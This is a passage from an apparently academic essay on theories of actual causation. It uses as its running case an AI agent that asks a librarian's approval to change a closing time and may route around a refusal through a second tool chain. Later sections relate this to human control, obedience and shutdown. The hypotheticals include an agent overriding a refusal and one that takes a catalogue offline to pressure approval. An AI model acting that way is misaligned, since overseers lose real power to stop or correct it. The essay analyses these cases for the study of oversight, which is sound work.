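Switch: R1 = A, R2 = not-A, S = R1 or R2

Early preemption: R1 = A, R2 = not-A and G, S = R1 or R2

When G is 1, "not-A and G" has the same value as "not-A", so both models predict the same events whichever answer the librarian gives. The second model can also describe an agent that is not ready to go on. If G is 0 and the librarian refuses, R1 = 0, R2 = (1 and 0) = 0, and S = 0.

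In *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, Yablo gives a reason why this small addition might matter. He first asks whether an event is even a candidate for being a cause. To be a candidate, it must belong to a group of events such that the effect would not have happened if none of them had, and this must no longer hold if any event is left out of the group. In one of his examples, someone puts a bomb under Suzy's chair, she notices it and flees, and a later check-up finds her healthy. Yablo can find no second event whose absence, together with the bomb's, would have left her unhealthy, so the bomb is not a candidate for causing her good health.

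The trainee's shot is a candidate because it has a partner, her readiness. Removing both would have saved the victim, but removing either one alone would not. The approval also has a partner if the model includes G, but not otherwise, because without G, S is 1 whatever the librarian answers.

### Whether G is in the world

Both stories seem to contain G, so its presence doesn't seem to be a real difference between them. The supervisor fires only if she is ready to, the train takes the left-hand track only if that track is sound, and the agent goes on after a refusal only because of its training, its instructions and the access it has. Yablo speaks of events, and a standing readiness may not be one, but there was an event when somebody configured the agent to go on.

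Hitchcock's 2001 model of the assassins' story leaves out G, the variable for the supervisor's readiness, and has her fire if the trainee does not. When he includes a variable for the bullet in flight, his equations are the same as the switch's except for the letters. He still counts the trainee's shot as a cause, and it is hard to believe that anyone would withdraw that judgment on learning that the model left out a variable.

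Hitchcock requires that a good model's equations imply nothing false about what would have happened, and that they not make one event depend on another that is not distinct from it. The model should also leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously, a requirement he calls pragmatic. Whether to include G depends mainly on this last condition. The library's technicians could refuse the agent a thousand times in a test copy of the record. If the agent stopped in fifty of those trials, a model without G would leave out something that varies. If it never stopped, G = 0 might be too remote to include.

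Such trials would be informative about the agent but a poor test of causation. Someone would still have to decide how rare is too rare. Worse, by this test the trainee's shot would stop being a cause if his supervisor became reliable enough, yet a court would be very unlikely to acquit him just because his supervisor had never been known to hesitate.

### The same witness for both

Without a ranking of situations by normality, and with separate variables for the two chains, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition treats the two structures alike. It counts the approval as a cause because S becomes 0 if we hold R2 at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0. The same step works for early preemption, with G still at 1:

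R1 = 0, R2 = 0 (held), S = 0 or 0 = 0

The trainee's shot is therefore a cause too. G cannot change this result, because G appears only in the equation for R2, and fixing R2 by hand discards that equation.

If neither the trainee nor the supervisor had fired, the victim would have lived. Hitchcock thinks people find the case easy because this thought is simple. To follow Lewis's chain of dependence, they would have to imagine the bullet vanishing in mid-air after the trainee has fired, which Hitchcock thinks takes a trained philosopher. But it is just as easy to think that if the librarian had refused and the agent had not gone on, the record would still show four o'clock. So the simplicity of the thought doesn't explain why people accept one verdict and resist the other.

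In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther regard this as a problem of principle. Holding the unused route fixed makes the trainee's shot a cause, but it also makes the flip a cause. They also doubt that anyone can say when this step is legitimate. To show that the falling boulder saved the hiker, one has to suppose that it never fell but was still flying at his head. Hitchcock calls this reasoning correct but bizarre. Andreas and Günther ask why it is any less bizarre to suppose that Suzy never threw and that Billy's rock, thrown as accurately as before, still missed.

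### Two chains or one

Hitchcock's answer for some cases depends on whether the two routes are really distinct. He considers McDermott's man who detonates a bomb with his left hand because a dog has bitten his right. If each hand has its own variable, we can hold fixed that he did not use his right hand, and the bite then counts as a cause of the explosion. But this requires that if the dog had not bitten him and he had still not used his right hand, he would not have used his left hand either. Hitchcock thinks that is false, or at best indeterminate, because the man wanted the bomb to go off. The two hands therefore belong in one variable.

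The library's technicians can run this test by disabling the second chain and watching what the agent does when the librarian refuses. If the agent respects her objection to the first chain, it will stop, and the record will keep its old closing time. The equation R1 = A is then accurate, and the approval is a cause under the modified definition.

Another agent might run the first chain despite her refusal, because that is now the only way to reach five o'clock. R1 = A is false of this agent. Its equation is R1 = A or not-R2. Hold R2 at 0 again and set A to 0:

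R1 = 0 or 1 = 1, S = 1 or 0 = 1.

S also stays at 1 if we hold R1 at 1, and if we hold nothing fixed, the second chain runs. The approval is not a cause of the end state, and it would not have stopped the first chain from running once the second was unavailable.

This is a difference in what the agents do, so redrawing the model can't remove it. It distinguishes the trainee from the agent that uses whichever chain remains, because if the trainee and his supervisor both hold their fire, nobody shoots. But it doesn't distinguish him from the first agent. It also doesn't distinguish him from Hall's engineer, because if the switch is set to the left and the left-hand track is closed, the train won't arrive by the right-hand track.

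### Asymmetry and the trainee

The asymmetry principle excludes the approval because a refusal would also have been a cause of the new closing time. It may also exclude the trainee's shot. If he had held his fire, the supervisor would have shot because he did not, and her shot would have killed the victim. If dependence is enough for causation at each step, and causation carries across the steps, then his not shooting would have caused the death, so under the principle his shot cannot be a cause.

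Adding G does not help. The trainee's restraint and the supervisor's readiness together guarantee the supervisor's shot, and readiness alone does not. The restraint therefore contributes to the death in Beckers and Vennekens's sense, so their simplest definition does not count the trainee's shot as a cause. This definition matches the majority's answer about the engineer, but almost nobody shares its result about the trainee.

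The supervisor's own decision might be said to break the connection, so that a trainee who loses his nerve does not cause the death, but this does not cover a case where a device replaces the supervisor and fires automatically if he does not. His shot still seems to be a cause in that case, though nobody's decision would come between his restraint and the victim's death. Saying that restraint is an absence and that absences cause nothing does not help either. The engineer's alternative is to leave the switch alone, which is also an absence, so this claim would remove the objection to counting her flip as a cause.

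Under Beckers and Vennekens's treatment of uncertain backups, the trainee's shot was possibly a cause if the facts leave open whether the supervisor would have fired. This is weaker than what people believe about the trainee, and the approval would also be possibly a cause wherever it is open whether the agent would have gone on without it. A defender who wants to say that the trainee's shot was definitely a cause and that the approval definitely was not needs a stricter account of when an absence would have brought about the effect.

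### Leaving the result open

Andreas and Günther have tried to draw the line with a different kind of test. They ask whether the candidate would settle the effect from a starting point at which the effect is still open. Beckers sets out their 2025 definition, which has four main steps:

1. Start with the actual values and set some of them aside, until the equations and the remaining values leave it open whether the candidate cause happened and whether the effect happened.
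2. Set aside no more than this requires.
3. Add the candidate cause. The effect must now follow.
4. Check the values set aside. If a variable is neither upstream nor downstream of the candidate, its actual value must be more deviant than the alternative, meaning roughly that it departs further from what is normal or proper.

The definition also requires us to keep the equation of everything downstream of the candidate.

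For the switch, we first set aside every value and keep only the three equations. They give S = A or not-A, which is 1, so the record shows five o'clock whatever the librarian answers. Since we cannot leave the end state open, the approval fails the test at the first step and is not a cause.

With G back in the model, the equations give S = A or (not-A and G), which is open if we know neither A nor G. We can keep the fact that R2 is 0, which means only that the librarian approved or the agent was not ready to go on. S then equals R1, which equals A, so both her answer and the end state remain open. Keeping G = 1 as well would settle both, because if the agent was ready and the second chain did not run, she must have approved. We therefore have to set G aside. Adding A = 1 makes both R1 and S equal to 1, so the effect follows.

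The trainee's shot meets the definition through the same steps. It satisfies the fourth because the supervisor's readiness to kill someone violates a moral norm. The simple switch fails at the first step, so the definition distinguishes the two stories as people do. Applying it never involves supposing that the trainee held his fire and that the supervisor, though ready to shoot, also held his.

It does so, however, only if one story has a G and the other has none.

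### The extended switch

Hitchcock's *Structural Equations and Causation* (2009), a reply to Hall's criticism of structural-equation accounts, attacks this assumption. According to Beckers, Hitchcock challenged the supposed difference between early preemption and the switch with an example that Andreas and Günther later called the extended switch. The example rests on the idea that a track can carry a train only if the switch is set to it and the track is sound and clear. If we add such a condition, G, for the left-hand track, the equation for that track becomes R2 = not-A and G, and the engineer's story has the same structure as the trainee's.

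Any test that uses only equations and values must then give the same answer for both cases. The 2025 definition can separate them because its fourth step also depends on norms. A sound railway track violates no norm, so we may not set G aside, and the flip fails the definition. The supervisor's readiness does violate a norm, so the trainee's shot passes.

Andreas and Günther once thought that structure was enough. Beckers reports that their 2022 definition reached the same verdict on the simple switch, the extended switch and a third model from Halpern by relying only on structural features. One can see how structure might do this by attending to symmetry. In a footnote, Andreas and Günther say that the two positions of a switch are supposed to be on a par, as a neuron's firing and not firing are not. If the left-hand track has to be clear, then so does the right-hand one. In the library,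 the first chain also needs something besides an approval, which is that nothing blocks it:

R1 = A and not-B1

R2 = not-A and G

S = R1 or R2

Combined with the open starting point, asymmetry means that an event counts as a cause only if it can settle an open result and its absence could not have settled that result too. If we keep G = 1 and set everything else aside, S = (A and not-B1) or not-A. This result is open, because the record would stay unchanged if she approved and the first chain were blocked. A refusal would settle it by making S = 1, so her approval does not count as a cause.

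Without B1, a refusal cannot do this. If we keep G = 1, then S = A or not-A, so S is 1 whether or not the human approves. If we don't fix G, a refusal leaves S equal to G, whose value we don't know. If we instead keep R2 = 0, a refusal makes S = 0. The trainee's shot is therefore a cause, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a moral judgment about anyone.

This is the most promising structural proposal because it identifies what is special about a switch. Its weakness is that the trainee's route also has conditions, since his gun must be loaded and must not jam. Someone who insists on realism about the tracks can hardly object to including these conditions. If we add B1 to his story to represent a jammed gun, his equations become those of the symmetrical switch. His not shooting could then settle an open result through the supervisor, and the two-sided test excludes his shot too.

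The table gives the verdicts on whether A = 1 caused S = 1, for the approval and for the trainee's shot alike.

| Test | Switch | With G | With G and B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No |
| Modified definition, without normality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetry, with contributing | No | No | No |
| Open result, 2025 version, G deviant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open result, 2025 version, G not deviant | No | No | No |
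| Open result, tested on both sides | No | Yes | No |

The last row is the only one where the answer changes twice because of the equations alone. It gives the popular verdicts only if we describe the trainee with the middle column and the engineer with either of the other columns.

### Seven definitions

Beckers's 2026 paper is about the whole series of definitions that these belong to. Andreas and Günther published seven definitions in seven papers between 2020 and 2025, and they sort them into three competing kinds. In a counterfactual account, the test is whether the effect would have failed to occur if the cause had not occurred. In a factual account, the test is whether the effect follows when we start with both open and then suppose that the cause occurred. In a regularity account, the test is whether the cause belongs to a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws, suffices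 for the effect.

Beckers proves that the 2025 definition, which Andreas and Günther present as factual, gives the same verdicts in every model as a 2024 definition that they present as a regularity account. He then proves that it is also equivalent to a counterfactual definition, whose first step is to check whether the effect fails to follow when we suppose that the cause did not occur. In the library example, this second equivalence holds because step 3 already requires the end state to follow from an approval, given the facts we have kept. If it also followed from a refusal, it would follow whichever answer she gave, and it would never have been open. So here the end state is open exactly when it does not follow from a refusal.

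Someone could object that two definitions may agree on every case and still explain causation differently. Beckers grants this, but replies that Andreas and Günther argue for the factual approach by pointing to its better verdicts, and a counterfactual definition gives exactly the same verdicts. So for the approval switch, starting from an open result is not independent evidence for the majority's view, because it restates a question about what would follow from a refusal.

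His second finding is more relevant to the trainee. In their papers up to 2022, Andreas and Günther mostly used structure alone to distinguish the switch from early preemption, and they criticized other accounts for failing to do so. (Under one definition from 2021, the act is a cause in both, which Beckers believes nobody had noticed.) In 2022 they also criticized Halpern for relying on normality to get the switch right. But in their two 2024 papers, they rely on deviancy themselves for the alternative models of the switch.

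Beckers presents this as a dilemma. If the difference is structural, their later definitions are wrong about some versions of the switch. If the difference is one of deviancy, those definitions imply that the first act is not a cause whenever the backup is perfectly proper, as in his example of a surgical trainee. In that case, they can also no longer object to accounts on which there is no structural difference. He concludes that intuitions their own proponents have revised cannot serve as fixed data for choosing between definitions.

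The dilemma is effective against this series of definitions, and it shows that the difference between the trainee and the engineer can't be determined from the diagrams alone. It is a weaker objection to the belief that there is some difference, since philosophers may change their minds for good reasons, as Hall did about switches. *The Epochetic Analysis*, which Andreas and Günther wrote before Beckers's paper, maintains that the flip is not a cause in four versions of the switch.

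### What would settle it

Tests on the agent can settle part of the question. Besides refusing its requests repeatedly and disabling the second chain, the technicians could break the first chain after an approval, to see whether the second responds to the librarian's answer or to the failure of the first. If it responds to the failure, it is a backup that differs from a switch, because the equation is R2 = not-R1 and the modified definition no longer treats the two answers alike. After an approval, we can hold R2 at 0, and a refusal then leaves the old closing time in place, so the approval is a cause. After a refusal, R1 is 0 and R2 is 1. The refusal is not a cause, because setting A to 1 leaves S at 1 whether we hold nothing, hold R2 at 1, or hold R1 at 0, which makes the second chain run.

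But the supervisor in Hitchcock's story acts if the trainee fails to pull the trigger, and the story doesn't cover a shot that misses, so she is not a backup of this kind. She has the same place in the equations as an agent that starts its second chain after a refusal. Further facts about the mechanism may therefore not help with the two cases that people judge differently, and the next thing to examine is the judgments.

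That would take matched stories. One pair could describe the same railway with and without a sentence about the condition of the unused track. If people called the flip a cause only when they had read the sentence, their judgment would depend on G. Another pair could vary what is already under way. Hall's train is moving before the engineer acts, and the same train arrives by either track, whereas nothing is heading for the victim until somebody fires. In a modified railway story, an engineer could start a train on the right-hand track while a colleague waits to start another on the left if she does not. The equations are still those of the switch, but she looks much more like the trainee. If people judged her as they judge the trainee, the difference between a switch and a backup would lie in a physical feature that the equations leave out, and the approval would be like flipping Hall's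 switch where one running process carries out both chains.

A third pair of cases could keep the mechanism constant and change only whether the backup ought to be there. The two famous stories differ in this respect as well as in the others, because the supervisor's readiness to kill is wrong and there is nothing wrong with a railway track being sound. If people's judgments depended on that difference, they would have a reason, good or bad, for treating the trainee and the engineer differently even if the same equations described both cases.

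## Whether norms should decide what counts as a cause

If the same equations can describe the trainee assassin and the engineer, a definition that separates the two has to use something besides equations, perhaps what is normal or proper. Hall argued in 2007 that definitions need an addition of this kind anyway, because two stories can have identical equations and still differ in what causes what.

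### Identical equations

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, illustrate the problem with an assassin who has poison ready but changes his mind. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused him to survive, because there was no poison for it to counteract. But the equation for his survival has the same form as the one for the dry forest:

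Survival = no poison or antidote

Fire = lightning or match

In each story, both conditions on the right side of the equation hold. If the lightning and the match both contribute to the fire, an account that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the antidote the same way.

Another of their examples has the equations of a switch. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the coffee, and the second adds poison only after the antidote is in. Let A be 1 if the first adds the antidote, R2 be 1 if the coffee stays free of poison, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then R2 = not-A and S = A or R2. The same equations describe an assassin who poisons a drink that a backup would otherwise have poisoned, and also the library if the model includes only the second tool chain. Yet most people say that the assassin caused the death but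 that the antidote did not cause the survival.

Hall's explanation is that the equations leave out which states are defaults and which are deviations. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) defines a default as the value we would expect if we knew of no intervening cause. A system in a default state stays in it unless something disturbs it. Someone drinking coffee is alive by default, but Lazarus, who is already dead when his story begins, is dead by default. Poison and death are therefore deviations in the assassin's story, while clean coffee and survival are defaults in the bodyguards' story.

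### Hall's improved account

Hall built this distinction into a new definition. He calls a possible situation a reduction of the actual one if it obeys the equations and every variable has either its actual value or its default value. An event is a cause if the effect depends on it in the actual situation, or in some reduction where the event and the effect both still occur.

In the forest, we may return the match to its default, where nobody drops it. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. In the coffee story, the absence of poison is already the default, so no reduction contains poison and survival never depends on the antidote.

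In the approval switch, the approval must still occur in any reduction, and A = 1 determines R1, R2 and S. The only reduction is therefore the actual situation. The end state does not depend on the approval there, so the approval is not a cause.

The result can change if the model includes G, the agent's readiness to go on after a refusal. Suppose the default is G = 0. The first chain still updates the record when A = 1 and G = 0, so this setting is a reduction. In that reduction, a refusal would leave the record unchanged, so the approval is a cause. If the default is G = 1, this reduction is unavailable and the approval is not a cause. Applying Hall's account here therefore requires first deciding whether the agent's readiness is a default.

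On Hitchcock's idea of a state that persists by itself, whether the agent's readiness is a default depends on where the story begins. A configured agent stays ready until somebody changes it, so its readiness is a default if the story begins with the request to the librarian, but a deviation brought about by the technicians if the story begins before they configured it. One could say the same of the supervising assassin, who had made up her mind before the trainee took aim. Anyone who treats her readiness as a deviation and the agent's as a default needs a reason for starting the two stories at different points.

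Hitchcock uses defaults for a more cautious principle. He takes all the variables on the paths from a candidate cause to an effect and calls this network self-contained if each variable takes its default value whenever the variables in the network that directly affect it do. In a self-contained network, he thinks, our judgments closely follow the but-for test. The approval switch's network is not self-contained, because the default answer starts a chain whether that answer is approval (the first chain) or refusal (the second). His principle therefore does not apply to the switch, or to the case of a backup assassin who acts when the first does not.

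It does yield a result when the agent waits for the librarian to reply. Her default is then silence, so neither chain runs. This network is self-contained, and her approval passes the but-for test when compared with silence, so it is a cause.

### Ranking whole situations

Halpern and Hitchcock compare how normal whole situations are instead of classifying single states. A situation gives a value to every variable in the model, and those values need not satisfy the model's equations. One situation is more normal than another if some of its values are more typical and none is less typical. If each is more typical in some respect, the two are usually incomparable, which is different from being equally normal. "Typical" covers what happens often, what is morally right, what an institution's policy requires and how a machine is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that variables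 typically follow their equations unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

Their rule is that an event is a cause only if some witness describes a situation at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern (2008) introduced an earlier version in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, citing the psychologists Kahneman and Miller. They observed that when people imagine an event undone, they more readily change what was exceptional in its history than what was routine.

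*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* applies the rule to an office where the last pens run out because an assistant and a professor each take one. Policy allows assistants, but not professors, to take pens. Both acts pass the but-for test, but only the professor's is a cause under the rule, because the situation in which only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than the actual one, while the situation in which only the professor takes one is less normal.

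The witness for the antidote is a situation with poison and without antidote. Poisoning coffee is atypical, but so is adding an antidote to it. The witness and the actual situation are therefore incomparable in normality, and the rule doesn't count the antidote as a cause.

In the two-track model, the witness for the flip is a train that takes neither track, and Halpern rejects it by the same rule. In the library, the corresponding witness is a refusal after which neither chain runs, which violates the equation R2 = not-A.

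Under the modified definition, however, Suzy's throw has a similar witness, in which Billy's well-aimed rock misses with nothing in its way. This violates the equation for Billy's rock, just as the stalled train violates the equation for the left-hand track. If violating an equation makes a situation less normal, neither the flip nor the throw is a cause; otherwise both are. To count only the throw as a cause, Halpern would need a specific reason to rank the inexplicable miss as more normal than the stalled train.

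The updated definition avoids this problem because it also lets us suppose that Billy never threw. That situation is ordinary and violates no equation, while every witness for the flip in the two-track model violates one. But the updated definition still gives the wrong answer in Schumacher's case of two blocked tracks, where the rule allows the witness because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one.

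When both chains in the library are blocked, the modified definition does not count the approval as a cause of the failure, but the approval is still part of one. With B1 = 1 and B2 = 1, changing A alone or B2 alone leaves the record as it was, but changing both gives

S = (0 and 0) or (1 and 1) = 1.

The normality rule does not remove this joint cause, because its witness is more normal than the actual situation. Halpern says Schumacher's case is not a problem for his new definition, but that is true only if part of a cause does not count as a cause.

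### The two meanings of a refusal

Halpern and Hitchcock's rule applies directly to an agent that asks permission, though their examples do not include one. With separate variables for the two chains, the witness for the approval is the world in which the librarian refuses (A = 0), neither chain runs (R1 = 0 and R2 = 0), and the record still shows four o'clock (S = 0). Suppose for now that approving and refusing are equally normal.

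If a refusal would have meant "not this way", the library intended the second chain to run after it, so an agent that did nothing would be malfunctioning. That makes the witness less normal than the actual situation, so the approval is not a cause.

If a refusal would have meant "not at all", the agent would have been obliged to stop. The witness then describes what ought to happen after a refusal, which is a specific reason not to treat a departure from the second equation as abnormal. The actual situation is also proper, since the librarian gave permission and the agent used it. The witness is therefore at least as normal as the actual situation, so the approval is a cause.

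This second verdict assumes that the ranking is based on proper conduct. If it is based on usual behaviour instead, an agent that regularly carries on after refusals would be acting unusually if it stopped. The witness is then less normal, so the approval is not a cause.

| A refusal would have meant | Proper conduct sets the ranking | Usual behaviour sets the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| "Not this way" | Not a cause | Not a cause |
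| "Not at all" | Cause | Not a cause |

The equations are the same in all four cells. The agent would have changed the record after a refusal even in the cell where the approval is a cause.

Someone might give weight to both standards. Suppose the library regards the agent's readiness to override a refusal as a fault, even on days when nobody refuses. The updated definition lets us consider a situation in which the agent lacks this readiness, the librarian refuses and the agent stops. This situation is free of the fault but less usual than the actual one. If neither standard takes precedence, the two situations are incomparable.

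Whether the approval is a cause then depends on how the rule is worded. Halpern and Hitchcock require a witness to be at least as normal as the actual situation. This excludes incomparable witnesses, so the approval is not a cause. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) describes the rule as disallowing situations that are less normal than the actual one. Taken literally, this would allow incomparable situations, and the approval would be a cause. But this looser wording would also make the antidote in the harmless coffee a cause of survival, which the ranking was supposed to prevent.

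The assumption that both answers are equally normal also matters. Suppose the librarian approves ninety-nine requests in a hundred and normality is ranked by usual behaviour, so that a refusal is less normal than an approval. If the agent always stops when she refuses, her approval is a but-for cause of the new closing time. But the only witness contains a refusal, so under the rule the approval did not cause the update. Beckers points out that conditions of this kind generally stop dependence from being sufficient for causation. Here the result is hard to accept, because the librarian could have kept the old hours by refusing.

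### The trainee surgeon

Beckers objects to letting norms decide by continuing the story of the trainee assassin. The victim turns out to be alive and reaches a hospital, where a trainee surgeon removes the bullet and saves him. Her supervisor is standing by to operate if she loses her nerve.

The equations are the same as in the assassins' story. Beckers thinks the most intuitive verdicts are plausibly the same too, so that each trainee caused the outcome. But the supervising surgeon ought to be ready. Andreas and Günther's later definitions require a deviant backup, so they imply that the trainee did not cause the patient to survive. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule gives the same result if moral norms set the ranking, because a situation in which neither surgeon helps the patient is less normal than the actual one.

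The supervising surgeon is like an intended fallback after a refusal that means "not this way", and the supervising assassin is like an agent that would override a refusal that means "not at all". If the trainee surgeon saved the patient even though her backup was entirely proper, then the fact that the second chain is proper is not enough to explain why an approval is not a cause.

One reply is to use defaults without moral content. If a person's readiness to intervene counts as a deviation whether it is good or bad, both trainees are causes under Hall's improved account. This seems the better way to treat the surgeons, but it gives up the idea that norms of conduct decide what counts as a cause. Whether the approval is a cause would then not depend on what the librarian would have meant by refusing.

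Beckers offers no survey of how people judge the surgeon, and someone who defends the ranking could reply that the patient would have survived anyway. But the same reply applies to the assassin's victim, who would have died anyway, and almost nobody accepts it in that case.

### Causal judgment and blame

Supporters of the normality ranking can point to experiments. Halpern and Hitchcock cite findings that people are more likely to call an act a cause if they think it morally wrong (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong) or if it violates a policy (Knobe and Fraser). Hitchcock and Knobe found the same effect with norms of proper functioning. The last result helps supporters most, because nobody holds a machine part morally responsible for malfunctioning, so a wish to blame someone cannot explain every effect of norms.

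"Normal" can also mean "likely". *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) suggests appealing to normality as a partial remedy for a case in which Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit combination. Guessing the combination would be extremely abnormal in this sense, and we can exclude that possibility without judging Bob.

The experiments are less informative about the approval switch. They vary whether the person, act or part that people are judging has violated a norm. The librarian's approval is proper on both readings of a refusal. The readings differ in whether the agent would have behaved properly if the librarian had refused, and evidence about wrongful acts does not show that people's causal judgments respond to that difference.

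*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) offers a competing explanation of why norms matter. It considers a speaker choosing which of two causes of a house fire to mention to someone who might want to prevent similar fires. If the fire needed both causes, the speaker should cite the less usual one. If either was enough, the speaker should cite the more usual one. On this account, normality affects which cause is worth mentioning, but both events remain causes. This explanation fits the case of the professor and the assistant well. But it cannot settle the dispute about the approval, because a speaker can select only from what is already a cause.

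Critics of the ranking fear that it makes causation subjective and value-laden. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the objectivity lies in the causal model, which *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) calls "the objective core of causation". Once someone has chosen suitable variables, there is a fact about which equations are correct, and interventions can test them. Judgments of actual causation serve the narrower purpose of assigning responsibility afterwards, so Halpern and Hitchcock think norms have a legitimate place in them. People still cannot choose any norms they like. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm, for example, has to defend her view of what was normal.

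This reply answers the charge that the equations are subjective, but it makes the causal verdict less useful as evidence of responsibility. If an investigator calls the approval a cause because the agent should have stopped after a refusal, her verdict already relies on a judgment about proper conduct, so she cannot use it as independent evidence that someone behaved improperly.

The ranking is also better at representing disagreements than at resolving them. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who fails to water a homeowner's flowers, which die in hot weather. Philosophers have held that such omissions are never causes, that they are causes, that they have a secondary status, and that the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce all four views by changing the ranking without changing the equations. This flexibility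 is useful in a theory of why people disagree. But two librarians who disagree about the approval would learn only that one ranks situations by what the agent should do and the other by what it usually does. They would still need a reason to prefer one ranking.

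## What the answer means for human control and responsibility

Two librarians who can't agree on how to rank situations might get further by asking why they want to know whether the approval caused the new closing time. Someone writing a history of the record wants to know which events led to the change, and including the approval does little harm. But the historian's definition of a cause may mislead someone who asks whether the library's staff had the agent under control, or who should answer for a wrong closing time.

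### Control over the result

The librarian does not control whether the record shows five o'clock, because in the approval switch it shows five o'clock whichever answer she gives. To control it, she would need one answer that leads to that result and another that prevents it.

This remains true under a definition that counts her approval as a cause. In the model with a variable for each chain, Halpern's modified definition counts whichever answer she gives as a cause of the new closing time, so she is certain to cause the change and unable to stop it. The definition may be right about causation, but causing the change in this sense does not show that she had control.

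A but-for verdict is better evidence because it compares her answer with the alternative, but it covers only one occasion. Suppose a network fault would have stopped the second chain that morning. Her approval was then a but-for cause of the update, yet nobody could have relied on her refusal to prevent it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a foregone conclusion if it comes about reliably without any action, which is why humanity does not control the sunrise. By this standard, the librarian controls only which chain runs, because she gets five o'clock whatever she answers and cannot get four o'clock even if she wants it.

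Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to someone specific, at a specific level. If the library has decided to close at five o'clock and provided the second chain as a fallback, it controls the closing time. Control over the route may then be all the librarian needs, if by refusing she would mean "not this way". If she would mean "not at all", she lacks a power that the request for approval seemed to offer her.

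The 2026 paper *Can AI systems have free will?* applies a similar standard to the control that AI systems might have over their own actions. According to the paper, an intention is a difference-making cause of an action only if two counterfactuals are true. For the librarian, the corresponding counterfactuals are that an approval would lead to five o'clock and that a refusal would not, and only the first is true.

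Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human roles by their causal structure. A human "in the loop" is like a gate, because the process produces no output without their contribution. A human "on the loop" stands outside a process that runs by default but can prevent, modify or override its output. They compare this second role to a switch, but their switch can change the result, unlike Hall's. If the agent treats silence as a refusal, the librarian has neither role with respect to the closing time. If it waits for her reply, she is in the loop, because the record stays the same until she answers. But both answers lead to the same record, so a process can require a person's answer even when the choice of answer doesn't affect the result.

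Baum and Laux warn that someone who clicks "approve" every time without real judgment is in the loop but not an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their classification and also holds that an approval step people pass routinely provides no oversight. The librarian's problem is different, because reading each request carefully would not give her more power over the closing time.

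Someone can also have control without doing anything, as when an overseer watches an agent she could stop and lets it continue. Baum and Laux think her restraint makes no causal difference to the agent's output if her endorsement wasn't required, although she would have prevented a defective output. One could object that her restraint passes the but-for test, since a veto would have changed the output, but she has the same control whichever view is right.

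### Obedience and reasons

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control formally for a human who may ask an AI system to shut down. Their running example is a chatbot that aims to keep a person talking. They call a system obedient if it is certain to shut down when we set the human's request to "shut down" by hand. If leaving the record alone takes the place of shutting down, the condition in the library is

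P(S = 0 | do(A = 0)) = 1,

where "do" marks an intervention. For an agent that always completes the second chain after a refusal, this probability is 0.

They also define a weaker condition, which requires only that the system never ignore a request it actually receives. An agent whose librarian always approves meets this condition without ever facing a refusal, so we can't tell from a long log of approvals whether the agent is obedient in the stronger sense.

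Obedience alone does not protect the human, so Carey and Everitt add two conditions. The human must be vigilant: she asks for a shutdown whenever stopping would be better on the information she has. The system must also be cautious: shutting it down does no harm overall. Without caution, an obedient system could still make itself indispensable. For example, the library's agent could take the catalogue offline before asking about the closing time and restore it only after an approval. It would respect a refusal, but the librarian would be under strong pressure to approve because refusing would leave the catalogue offline.

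They credit Turner with a simple test of whether someone is in control, which is whether the agent would still obey if she changed her mind. They prove that a system passes a formal version of this test, for every change of wishes and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. One failing system manipulates the human, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It shuts down whenever it should, but it obstructs anyone who simply wants it to obey. The approval switch has a similar fault, because a librarian who wants five o'clock gets it but would still get it if she changed her mind.

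Meaningful human control is a broader standard, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in 2018. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates its two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system would have behaved differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people had been different. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands its capabilities and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

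An agent that moves to the second chain responds to the librarian's reason if she would have refused because a colleague was using the record, but not if she would have refused because the staff were still discussing the hours. Baum and colleagues adopt a distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, and distal reasons, such as plans, values and institutional norms. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The library's agent could likewise respect every objection to a particular tool call and still break the rule that staff agree on the hours first.

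Tracking and obedience can conflict. Suppose the staff have agreed on five o'clock, but a librarian who missed the meeting refuses the request. An agent that goes ahead may be tracking the library's reasons while disobeying her. The framework doesn't specify whose reasons count, so it cannot settle this case until someone decides who has authority over the hours. Tracing may also lead past the librarian to a technician who knows what the agent does after a refusal. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) stresses that meaningful control requires people to understand how a system makes decisions, in addition to having operational authority. A librarian who sees only an "approve" button may lack this understanding.

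Both standards depend on what the agent would do if the librarian's answer or her reasons were different, and neither uses the concept of an actual cause.

### A hundred approvals and a hundred refusals

Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the same caution applies to a refusal button. Technicians can test what a refusal would do. In an invented example, they run 200 requests in a test copy of the record and randomly assign 100 approvals and 100 refusals. They then repeat the trial with a rule that enforces refusals by blocking the second chain.

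| Agent | Five o'clock after approval | Five o'clock after refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal not enforced | 98 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 0.01 |
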